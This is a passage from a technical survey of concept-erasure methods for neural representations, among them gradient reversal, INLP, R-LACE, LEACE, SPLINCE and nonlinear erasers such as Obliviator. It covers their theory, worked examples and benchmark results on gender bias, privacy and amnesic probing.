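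Fu and colleagues also argue that if their critic cannot exceed 55% accuracy, no event can differ in probability by more than 0.1 (2 × 0.55 − 1) between the two kinds of prompt. This holds only if no other critic could exceed 55% either. A better critic might find a larger difference, so the result from one particular critic gives only a lower limit on the largest difference. Fu and colleagues do acknowledge that removal may be incomplete if the critic is weak.

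Their measurements are better evidence than the theorem because they used separately trained recognisers. In 500 images from prompts naming everyday objects, a recogniser never detected the object. If the images are independent, the true detection rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. Without the critic, the rate was 7.8% for objects and 12.5% for celebrities, compared with 0.0% and 0.4% for the full method, so the critic clearly helped remove the visible concept. Testing the theorem's much stronger claim, that the two kinds of image are indistinguishable, would require training a new attacker to tell them apart.

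### Comparison with other penalties

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared gradient reversal with several alternatives. In its chest X-ray task, the network had to detect fluid around the lungs. In 95% of the training images, the patient was either a man with fluid or a woman without it, so the network could use sex as a shortcut. The test set reversed this pattern.

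The simplest alternative was rebalancing, which repeats images of the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis until sex no longer predicts the diagnosis. The other methods divide the representation into one part for the diagnosis and one for sex, then penalise dependence between them. Distance correlation compares how far apart patients are in one part with how far apart they are in the other, and it is zero only if the parts are independent. Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) trains a network to estimate the information that the parts share. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions with a fixed formula.

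The diagnosis score below is the percentage chance that the network ranks a random patient with fluid above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 50. The attacker is a new classifier that predicts a patient's sex from the 30 representations nearest to that patient's, on test data where sex and diagnosis are unrelated.

| Method | Diagnosis score, reversed test set | Attacker's accuracy on sex | Training time (minutes) |
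|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 84 | 67% | 2 |
| Gradient reversal | 64 | 69% | 19 |
| Gradient reversal, rebalancing | 72 | 61% | 8 |
| Distance correlation | 49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation, rebalancing | 85 | 54% | 3 |
| MINE | 85 | 52% | 52 |
| MMD | 49 | 82% | 5 |
| MMD, rebalancing | 77 | 60% | 1 |

Gradient reversal beat ordinary training but did worse than rebalancing the data, partly because diagnosis and sex were correlated in the training set. When the two match 95% of the time, any representation that determines the diagnosis carries at least 0.71 bit about sex, so the encoder cannot both preserve the diagnosis for the task head and hide sex from the critic. Rebalancing removes this conflict, and gradient reversal leaked less when combined with rebalancing on all three of the benchmark's datasets. The method did better on the other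 two datasets, handwritten digits and retinal scans. On the retinal scans, it scored 93 for diagnosis, compared with 74 for ordinary training, but an attacker could still detect the unwanted feature 76% of the time.

Rebalancing alone nearly matched the best diagnosis score, but an attacker could still predict sex from the representation two-thirds of the time, which is why the two measurements need separate columns. The task head had largely stopped using the information about sex. That may be enough for a reliable diagnosis, but it would not protect a patient's privacy.

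MINE, like gradient reversal, is adversarial. Its estimator is a critic that raises its estimate of the shared information while the encoder lowers it. Müller and Berens trained the estimator on additional batches after every encoder update, so it probably stayed closer to its optimum than the critic in gradient reversal did, which may explain part of MINE's success. The extra training also accounts for much of MINE's training time. Distance correlation with rebalancing, which is not adversarial and has no second network to train, did about as well in 3 minutes, compared with 52 for MINE.

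The poor scores for MMD are weak evidence about the penalty in general. Müller and Berens used it to make the two parts of the representation follow the same distribution, which does not ensure that they are independent. Two identical copies, for example, would have a discrepancy of zero but be completely dependent. Researchers usually remove a concept with MMD by comparing the representations of the two groups, here men and women, and the benchmark did not test that.

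Its representations also had only four numbers, far fewer than most networks use, and it used only one kind of attacker. Larger representations leave more room for a concept to survive in a form that one kind of attacker would miss. The full test set of retinal scans had 500 images, so the standard error is at least 2.2 points, and the best methods' attacker scores of 53% to 55% are hard to tell from chance.

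## Removing a concept from a finished representation with linear methods

In gradient reversal, the encoder and the critic both keep changing, and nobody can compute the best response to either. Linear methods make the problem solvable by restricting both sides. The encoder is already trained, and its representations can be edited only with an affine map, which multiplies every vector by one fixed matrix and adds a constant vector. The critic must be a linear classifier. Within these limits, a designer can find an edit that prevents every linear critic, rather than one particular critic, from recovering the concept. The encoder needs no retraining, so the edit also works on representations that someone else has published.

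### INLP

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. For a yes-or-no concept it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. Its score for a representation x is w·x plus a constant, where w is a vector of weights.
2. Delete the part of every representation that lies along w, by replacing x with x − w(w·x)/(w·w). The classifier now gives every example the same score.
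3. Train a new classifier on the edited representations and repeat, until no new classifier beats guessing the more common class.

Each round trains a new attacker to test whether the concept can still be predicted, and the result determines the next edit. One round is rarely enough, because other directions usually predict the concept too. Each new w is orthogonal to the earlier ones, so 35 rounds remove 35 dimensions.

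### R-LACE

INLP deletes whatever the current classifier uses, which may not be the deletion that hurts the next classifier most. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, therefore set up a proper game. The eraser picks an orthogonal projection P that deletes k dimensions, the critic picks weights θ to predict the concept from Px, and the objective is

the minimum over θ of the maximum over P of the critic's average loss.

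If the critic is a linear regression with squared error, the game between eraser and critic has an exact solution that removes only one dimension. The eraser computes the covariance of each coordinate with the concept, forms a vector from these covariances, and removes that vector's direction from the representation. What remains has no covariance with the concept, so the best regression predicts the concept's average value for every input.

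"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" reports no formula for the solution with logistic regression and relaxes the game instead. Projections do not form a convex set. For example, averaging the projection that deletes the first coordinate with the one that deletes the second gives a matrix that halves both coordinates and deletes neither. The relaxed method, R-LACE, allows all such averages. Training alternates between a gradient step for the critic and a gradient step for the matrix P. After each step for P, a correction moves it back into the allowed set.

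R-LACE has no general guarantee of finding the best projection, although it came close in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments. They describe the relaxed game as convex for one side and concave for the other, which would make it easy to solve. However, R-LACE chooses P to maximise the loss, and for a fixed critic the loss is convex in P rather than concave.

### When no linear classifier can beat a constant guess

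*LEACE* made an adversarial game unnecessary by deriving exactly what a successful edit must achieve. Let z be 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest, let p be the share of examples with the concept, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average representations of examples with and without it. The proof has three steps.

**Equal means are the same as zero covariance.** The covariance of x with z is the average of xz minus the product of the two averages:

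Cov(x, z) = p m₁ − p(p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

Both classes occur, so p(1 − p) is positive, and the covariance is zero exactly when m₁ = m₀.

**If the class means are equal, no linear classifier can beat a constant guess.** As explained earlier, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. When the means are equal, they all get the same score, so giving that score to every example does at least as well.

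**If the means differ, some linear classifier does better than the best constant guess.** Under cross-entropy, the best constant guess assigns every example the same probability p. If we add a weight vector w to this guess, the gradient of the average loss at w = 0 is the average of (p − z)x, which equals −Cov(x, z). When the covariance is not zero, moving w slightly in the direction of Cov(x, z) lowers the loss.

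With more than two classes, the same argument applies to each class's own yes-or-no label.

The theorem is about loss and does not fully apply to accuracy. Suppose one class has the value 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, while the other has −1 nine times in ten and 9 otherwise. Both classes average zero, yet a threshold at zero classifies 90% of examples correctly. A classifier trained by minimising cross-entropy would never learn that threshold, because it reaches its lowest loss by making the same prediction for every example. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about scores that measure ranking in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They also note that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser, since new data will have slightly different class means.

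The theorem also suggests a simple method called mean projection, which removes the direction between the two class means so that they coincide. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), this single projection removed gender information about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the remaining relationships between words less.

### The LEACE formula

Many affine edits make the class means coincide, including one that sets every vector to zero. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, is the edit with the smallest mean squared change:

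r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ).

Here μ is the average representation and W is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of x. The formula has three operations:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract μ and multiply by W, so that every direction has variance 1 and different coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. **Project.** Use the orthogonal projection P to pick out the part that covaries with the concept.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply that part by W⁺, which reverses the whitening, and subtract the result from x.

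Whitening matters because coordinates are often correlated. An orthogonal projection in the original space deletes a direction entirely. LEACE also removes the concept, but it uses the other coordinates to reconstruct as much of the deleted direction as it can. The LEACE solution stays the same even if the designer penalizes changes in some directions more than others.

Applying the LEACE formula requires only averages and covariances, with no gradient descent. LEACE removes one dimension for a yes-or-no concept and at most k − 1 for k classes, so the edit is small when the concept is simple. But *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats a whole second embedding as the concept. If the matrix of covariances between the two embeddings is invertible, exact LEACE deletes the entire representation, even when the covariances are small.

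### One example through every method

This example adapts one from *LEACE*. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal odds, and let x₂ be independent of z with mean 0 and variance 1. The representation is (x₁, x₂), where x₁ = z + x₂. Only x₁ is correlated with z, so the vector of covariances with z is (1, 0). The covariance matrix of the representation has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

INLP with least squares first finds the best linear predictor of z. This is x₁ − x₂, which equals z exactly, so w = (1, −1). Deleting this direction replaces both coordinates with their average, x₂ + z/2, which still has covariance 0.5 with z, so a new classifier can still predict z from it. The next round must delete the direction (1, 1), which removes the rest of the representation.

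The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so mean projection sets x₁ to zero. R-LACE's ideal one-dimensional solution is the same, because no other orthogonal projection that removes one dimension makes the means coincide. The mean squared change is 2, the variance of x₁.

For LEACE, the whitening matrix W has rows (2, −1)/√5 and (−1, 3)/√5, and it maps the covariance vector (1, 0) to (2, −1)/√5, which has length 1. The component of the whitened data along this vector is x₁ − x₂, or z, and unwhitening the vector gives (1, 0) again. LEACE therefore subtracts (z, 0) from the representation, which leaves (x₂, x₂). The mean squared change is 1.

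| Method | Edited representation | Mean squared change | Covariance of each coordinate with z |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (x₂ + z/2, x₂ + z/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| Mean projection or ideal R-LACE | (0, x₂) | 2 | 0 |
| LEACE | (x₂, x₂) | 1 | 0 |

The methods differ in which vector they use to measure the concept and which they use to subtract it, the predictor (1, −1) or the covariance (1, 0). INLP uses the predictor for both steps, which fails to align the means. Mean projection uses the covariance for both, so it subtracts all of x₁, including the harmless x₂ inside it. LEACE measures along the predictor and subtracts along the covariance.

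### Gender in word vectors and biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on GloVe, a published set of word vectors. They labelled 7,500 words as male-biased and 7,500 as female-biased by their position along the line from "she" to "he", which made the labels easy for a linear classifier to predict. After 35 rounds of INLP, the linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, though a small nonlinear network still reached 85%. Ten rounds lowered linear accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", lowered it only to 80.7%.

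They concluded from these results that gender occupies dozens or even hundreds of directions. The later R-LACE experiments contradicted this. Deleting a single direction from the same vectors brought accuracy to almost 50%, while INLP had not reached chance after deleting 20. By the theorem above, deleting one direction is enough to hide any yes-or-no concept from linear classifiers, because two class means can differ only along one line, so INLP needs many deletions because it picks the wrong directions.

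The same pattern appeared on short biographies collected from the web. The task was to predict a person's profession from the vector that BERT, a language model released in 2018, computes for the biography. The concept to remove was gender, and always guessing the more common gender is right 53.5% of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues obtained these results without changing BERT itself:

| Method | Dimensions deleted | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
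|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% |

They also trained BERT on the profession task with gradient reversal. The critics used in training ended close to chance, but new classifiers predicted gender with over 99% accuracy, compared with 96.9% after ordinary training on the task. The method failed far worse here than on tweets, which may partly reflect how they set up this baseline.

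On the same kind of data, *LEACE* brought linear gender classifiers down to chance with a small edit. R-LACE came close but took roughly a hundred times longer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared the two older methods, INLP and R-LACE, on a different concept, whether a language model's answer is correct. In five models, R-LACE reduced a detector's ranking score to about 0.5, which is chance. After 32 rounds of INLP, the score was still between 0.58 and 0.75.

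Hiding gender from linear classifiers made profession predictions fairer, but by varying amounts. The usual measure compares how often the classifier correctly identifies the profession of men and of women in each profession, then combines the gaps over all professions. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the edited vectors raised the gap to 0.158, but raised accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.1%. For a BERT model already trained on the task, R-LACE reduced the gap only from 0.123 to 0.117, even though accuracy at predicting gender fell to 54.6%. A designer who wants fair decisions should therefore measure the gap directly.

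### Measuring what a language model relies on

Erasure can also test whether a model uses a concept. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers delete a concept from one layer and check whether the model predicts words worse. The test is informative only if the edit deletes little else. In the *LEACE* paper's version of the test, with 18 parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left the part of speech partly predictable, while LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. The choice of eraser also changed the conclusion, since INLP did the most damage at BERT's sixth layer and LEACE at the eleventh.

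Amnesic probing also includes a control that deletes the same number of random directions. If BERT relies on the concept, deleting it should hurt performance more than the control does. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran this comparison for INLP, mean projection and LEACE in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Before any deletion, BERT predicted words with 94.1% accuracy.

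| Concept deleted | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

INLP failed the control in the top two rows, where it used 779 and 765 directions. BERT's standard representation has only 768 numbers, so the random control removed almost the entire representation. LEACE and mean projection passed in every row. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend starting with mean projection because it is simpler, and adding LEACE if the controls raise doubts.

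Deleting a concept from a single layer leaves later layers free to work it out again from context. Concept scrubbing, also introduced in *LEACE*, erases it at every layer. An edit at one layer changes what all later layers receive, so the procedure has to go in order:

1. Run labelled text up to the first layer and fit LEACE to the representations there.
2. Apply the edit and pass the edited representations to the next layer.
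3. Fit a new LEACE edit at that layer, and continue to the last one.

The experiments scrubbed part-of-speech information from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia, using about 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the edits and about as many to test them. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends mean projection to many classes. The last column is the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

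| Model | No edit | Random deletion | LEACE | SAL | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Deleting random directions has little effect, so the models clearly depend on directions that carry the part of speech. It is less certain how much they depend on the part of speech itself. The researchers point out that they would have overestimated this dependence if they had used only SAL, and LEACE probably overestimates it too. A model that had lost only grammatical categories should still predict better than one that ignores context, but three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse. Part of their loss must come from the later layers receiving representations unlike any they received in training.

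LEACE can also make vectors longer, which an orthogonal projection never does. In some early scrubbing runs, the vectors grew until the model's output became NaN. The fix was to blend LEACE with an orthogonal projection just enough to stop the total variance from rising. Any such blend still makes the class means equal.

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, applied scrubbing to a small model trained from scratch. The model was trained on sentences where phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, then tested on sentences where such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "gave the girl in the room a hat". The full model translated 47.0% of the test sentences correctly, and a subnetwork they isolated translated 91.4%. Scrubbing phrase boundaries reduced the subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero, both in translation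 and in a second task, converting sentences to logical formulas. Scrubbing grammatical relations had this effect only in the second task. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork uses syntax together with some other strategy.

### SPLINCE and later refinements

LEACE makes the smallest edit that removes the concept, regardless of what the representation is used for. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) also requires the edit to leave the representation's covariance with a task label unchanged. Its method, now called SPLINCE, makes the smallest edit that meets both requirements. A solution exists as long as the directions to keep and the directions to delete do not overlap.

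In the worked example, suppose the task is to predict y = z + x₂. The original coordinates have covariances 2 and 1 with y. LEACE outputs (x₂, x₂), which lowers the first covariance to 1. SPLINCE outputs (2x₂, x₂), which restores it to 2. However, SPLINCE's mean squared change is 2, twice that of LEACE, and it raises the total variance from the original 3 to 5.

Both outputs contain only x₂, so SPLINCE saves no extra information. Holsteg and colleagues prove more generally that if a linear classifier is retrained on the edited data without a regularizer, its predictions are the same for any two projections that delete the same directions. SPLINCE can help when the final classifier stays fixed, as in a language model, or is retrained with a penalty on large weights.

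They tested the fixed case on Llama models that complete sentences about people's jobs. They wanted to stop the model from assuming that a plumber is a man while keeping its knowledge that a waitress is a woman. They measured how much a one-point rise in a job's stereotype score, or in its factual gender score, multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". In Llama 2 7B, LEACE reduced the stereotype multiplier from 3.59 to 0.85 and SPLINCE reduced it to 0.79, where 1 means no effect. The factual multiplier started at 15.71 and became 12.14 with LEACE and 24.27 with SPLINCE. Preserving a covariance therefore strengthened the factual link in this case instead of keeping the model's behaviour the same. SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, and nobody has worked out in general when it should beat LEACE.

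Two later methods also try to preserve task performance. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, separate the concept from the task before applying an existing eraser. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by an average of 21.89 points, with similar leakage. He et al. equalise the means separately within each task label, for cases where concept and task are correlated.

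Other work extends the formula from deleting a concept to replacing it. Steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations, usually the difference between the average activations with and without a concept. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that projecting out this direction is the same as LEACE when the activations are already centred and whitened. The paper swaps a concept for its opposite by subtracting LEACE's correction twice. In the worked example, this gives (x₂ − z, x₂), which reverses z and leaves x₂ alone. The usual steering method reflects the whole first coordinate and gives (−x₂ − z, x₂), so it also reverses the x₂ in that coordinate. The paper's more general method, also called MidSteer, changes one concept into another without also changing the second into the first.

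All these guarantees assume the representation is finished. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) applies LEACE while an encoder is still learning to compress and transmit data. If the edit stays fixed, the encoder can move private information into directions the edit does not affect. The method therefore refits LEACE every five passes through the data, so the eraser and the encoder again adapt to each other.

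## What linear erasure leaves behind and what stronger erasure costs

Linear erasure can meet its guarantee without removing anything. In the earlier two-bit example, where the concept shows only when the bits are compared, the bits a and b are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal odds. The concept is their product, z = ab. The representation is therefore (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when z is +1, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when z is −1. Both class means are (0, 0), so LEACE leaves every vector unchanged. No linear classifier can reach a lower average cross-entropy than a constant guess, but a classifier that multiplies the two numbers always recovers z.

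### Kernelized erasure

One remedy is to add the product ab to the eraser's input. In the expanded representation (a, b, ab), the class means are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), so a linear method finds and deletes the third coordinate. Kernels make much larger expansions practical because a kernel is a formula that gives the dot product of two expanded vectors without constructing them. The quadratic kernel (1 + x·y)² corresponds to expanding two numbers into six, including their product, and the Gaussian kernel corresponds to an infinitely long expansion.

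Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, applied the R-LACE game in such expanded spaces, which they approximated with 1,024 numbers to keep the computation practical. After deleting one direction there, they trained a network to produce a vector with as many entries as the original, whose expansion matched the edited one. Converting back this way can remove other information, since in the example ab can become zero only if a or b does.

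They tested the method on gender in GloVe word vectors. Before erasure, attackers of every kernel type predicted gender with over 99% accuracy, compared with about 50% by chance. The table gives the attackers' accuracy after erasure.

| Kernel used for erasure | Attacker with the same kernel and settings | Attacker with the same kernel type, other settings | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
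| Linear | 54% | 54% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |

Changing a kernel's settings changes the expansion, so deleting a direction from one expansion may not hide the concept in another. Combining several kernels did not help either. The method did little damage to the vectors. On BERT's vectors for biographies, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 76.9% to 74.2%. But the neural network's accuracy was 97% for every kernel, including the linear one, so the nonlinear kernels gave no extra protection against it.

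### Matching whole distributions

Since equal means are not enough, a stronger eraser can try to make the two classes' entire distributions coincide. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this with LEOPARD, which looks for an orthogonal projection that keeps r dimensions and minimises the maximum mean discrepancy between the projected classes. With k a Gaussian kernel, the squared discrepancy is

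average k within class 1 + average k within class 2 − 2 × average k between the classes,

and it is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the example, projecting onto the first axis leaves +1 and −1 equally common in both classes, so the discrepancy is zero. Projecting onto the diagonal puts one class at ±√2 and the other at 0. The means still agree there, but the discrepancy is positive.

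LEOPARD handles strong linear signals poorly, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also ran a cascaded version that first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE. They compared it with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train a nonlinear network to spread out the representations within each concept class. The attackers were neural networks.

On GloVe, the cascaded version of LEOPARD kept 125 dimensions and cut the accuracy of predicting gender from 100% to 51.8%. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human similarity ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64, compared with 0.57 for FaRM and 0.58 for KRaM. On tweets labelled by dialect, LEOPARD did worse than both. With 15 dimensions left, attackers still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM both reduced accuracy on race to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. A projection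 can only delete whole directions, so it removes a lot of other information when a concept depends on combinations of many directions.

### Obliviator

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) replaces the projection with a series of small networks. Its objective uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For every pair of examples, one kernel measures the similarity of their representations and another measures the similarity of their concept values. HSIC is the average product of these similarities after centring. It is positive when examples with the same concept value have unusually similar representations.

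The opening example shows how the kernel matters. Let the similarity of two concept values be +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. Each of the four points then has these partners:

| Partner | Concept similarity | Linear kernel x·y | Quadratic kernel (1 + x·y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | +1 | 2 | 9 |
| The opposite corner | +1 | −2 | 1 |
| A neighbouring corner (two of these) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

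The average product is (2 − 2 − 0 − 0)/4 = 0 for the linear kernel and (9 + 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = 2 for the quadratic one. Replacing every point by (a, 0) makes the quadratic value zero too. With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC over the whole population is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent. It therefore replaces the critic with a formula, so no second network has to be updated as the first one changes.

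Obliviator repeats two steps:

1. Train an encoder with one hidden layer to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept. The loss also rewards HSIC between the output and the original representation, the encoder's current input and, if available, the task label.
2. Find functions of the encoder's output that have zero covariance with the concept but vary strongly with the things to be preserved. Their values become the input to the next encoder.

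The second step makes useful information easier for the next encoder to keep. Without it, a single encoder never reached full erasure, and accuracy on both gender and profession eventually oscillated.

Akbari and colleagues attacked each erased representation with three neural networks and seven support vector machines (SVMs), which classify by weighted similarity to training examples, and reported the highest accuracy. On biographies and two sets of tweets, Obliviator brought that maximum close to chance. The best rival in their two main comparisons stopped 8 to 14 points above it. Removing the last few points of accuracy took most of the time. With frozen BERT vectors and no profession labels, Obliviator took under three minutes to lower accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 60%, and more than five minutes to lower it from there to chance.

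### How much perfect erasure can keep

Let x be the original representation, h the erased one and z the concept. Since h is computed from x alone, the information it carries about x is also all it carries about x and z together:

I(h;x) = I(h;z) + I(h;x|z).

Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, which leaves

I(h;x) = H(x|z) − H(x|h,z) ≤ H(x|z).

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) builds on this bound. Erasure must remove at least the information that x carries about z, and it reaches the bound if h and z together determine x. In the opening example, x holds two bits and H(x|z) is one bit, so erasure must remove at least one bit. Keeping a and discarding b reaches the bound, because a is independent of z, and a and z together determine b, which equals a times z.

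The bound is easiest to reach when the groups have the same list of probabilities, because the eraser can then match each point in one group with an equally likely point in the other. Suppose one group has two points with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the other has two different points with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A deterministic eraser must merge all four points into one output, because no other way of merging them gives both groups the same output distribution. The eraser therefore keeps no information about x, although H(x|z) is 0.73 bit when the groups are equally common.

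Assigning points to outputs at random avoids this loss. The paper's method for unequal groups gives every group the same output distribution, usually by copying one group's, and randomizes where necessary. Copying the even group's 0.5 and 0.5 here keeps 0.55 bit. A different distribution reaches the bound in this example, although the paper states that unequal groups cannot reach it. With three outputs of probability 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the even group can split one of its points between the last two outputs, and the uneven group can split its more common point between the first two. The output is then independent of the group, and output and group together determine the point, so the eraser keeps the full 0.73 bit.

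These constructions assume a finite set of possible representations, none shared between groups. On real embeddings, the paper's method has to estimate the distributions from samples. It left less information about gender in GloVe and about religion in embeddings of online comments than competing methods did, but its guarantee no longer applied.

A high I(h;x) also does not ensure that the representation remains useful for a particular task. If the task is to predict b in the opening example, a representation that keeps only a meets the bound but is useless. When the task correlates with the concept, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 80% of one group's tweets are happy and 20% of the other's. A classifier whose predictions are independent of the group must predict "happy" equally often in both. If it predicts "happy" half the time, it is wrong on at least 30% of each group, and no other frequency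 does better. Perfect erasure therefore limits accuracy on that data to 70%, however good the original representation was.

Akbari and colleagues measured how the loss in accuracy grows with such a skew. They erased race from a sentiment model's representations of tweets without using the sentiment labels, and recorded sentiment accuracy as the best attack became less able to predict race.

| Larger group's share within each sentiment | Sentiment accuracy before erasure | With race accuracy at 65% | With race accuracy at 55% |
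|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

They attribute the growing loss to skewed samples, which bias the HSIC estimates. Better estimates might recover some of the loss, but not the part caused by the correlation itself. Erasure caused almost no loss in the balanced data, so rebalancing the data before fitting the eraser is worth trying first where possible.

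### Reconstruction with the concept supplied

The identity above also suggests a training objective. Among representations independent of z, the one that keeps the most information about x is the one with the lowest H(x|h,z), meaning that x is easiest to reconstruct from h and z together. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, accordingly train an autoencoder whose decoder receives the concept as an extra input. The loss is

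average squared reconstruction error + λ × HSIC between h and z.

The encoder does not need to store z in h, because the decoder already has it. Obliviator instead raises the HSIC between the output and the original to preserve information, but Simai and colleagues show that maximizing HSIC is a different goal from preserving information. HSIC depends on the kernel's shape, so raising it can favour representations that suit the kernel over those that hold the most information.

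The next table compares methods on biographies, using vectors from BERT without retraining it. Chance accuracy on gender is again about 53.5%. The last three rows are approximate, and each of the two studies trained its own attackers, so small differences between the studies mean little.

| Method | Source of the figures | Attackers' accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
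| None | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded, 50 dimensions | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD, cascaded, 150 dimensions | Saillenfest and Lemberger | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | Simai and colleagues | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | Simai and colleagues | 56% | 61% |
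| Autoencoder without profession labels | Simai and colleagues | 56% | 74% |

The autoencoder also did better than Obliviator on vectors from GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek models. In one of the two tweet tasks, it matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels. It beat that version at low leakage in the other task.

Simai and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence together erase a concept perfectly while keeping the most information. Training may never reach this solution. The theorem also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, which is not true of profession and gender. In simulations, small violations of this assumption caused correspondingly small losses.

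The decoder can also steer a model by reconstructing a representation with a different concept value. In a test on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, adding to each final-layer state the difference between its "non-toxic" and "toxic" reconstructions reduced the average toxicity of generated text from 0.163 to 0.074. A linear method that matches means and covariances reduced it to 0.078 when the text stayed equally close to the prompt, but its output was slightly less fluent.

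### Removing the wrong thing

An eraser can also damage information unrelated to the concept. INLP and gradient reversal both rely on a probe to find the concept, and Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may use other features even when the concept's own features predict it perfectly.

The reason is the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. On data that a linear classifier can separate, logistic regression approaches the classifier with the largest margin if training continues for long enough. Suppose g is a gender feature, p is a profession feature, and these four cases are equally common:

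| Gender | (g, p) | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Female | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Male | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The sign of g always gives the gender, with a margin of 1, but the direction (1, 1) has a margin of √2 because p helps on the two examples nearest the boundary. A maximum-margin probe therefore weights both features equally, although p and gender are uncorrelated overall. When INLP deletes that direction, half the examples lose their profession and the second coordinate becomes (p − g)/2, so a profession classifier that used only p before the edit now depends on gender too. The next round deletes the only direction left. Mean projection and LEACE avoid this failure because the class means differ only in g, so they leave p unchanged.

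Gradient reversal has a similar weakness. Kumar and colleagues describe a case where two encoders both keep the probe's accuracy at 50% and allow perfect accuracy on the task. The encoder that mixes in gender information gives the task classifier a larger margin, so training favors it.

The experiments covered synthetic data, tweets and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. As the correlation between task and concept rose, INLP removed more of the information needed for the task, until the classifier could only guess. Even when the starting classifier did not use the concept, INLP either lowered its accuracy or made it use the concept. Adversarial training usually left about as much of the concept as ordinary training did.

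### Leakage within a task class

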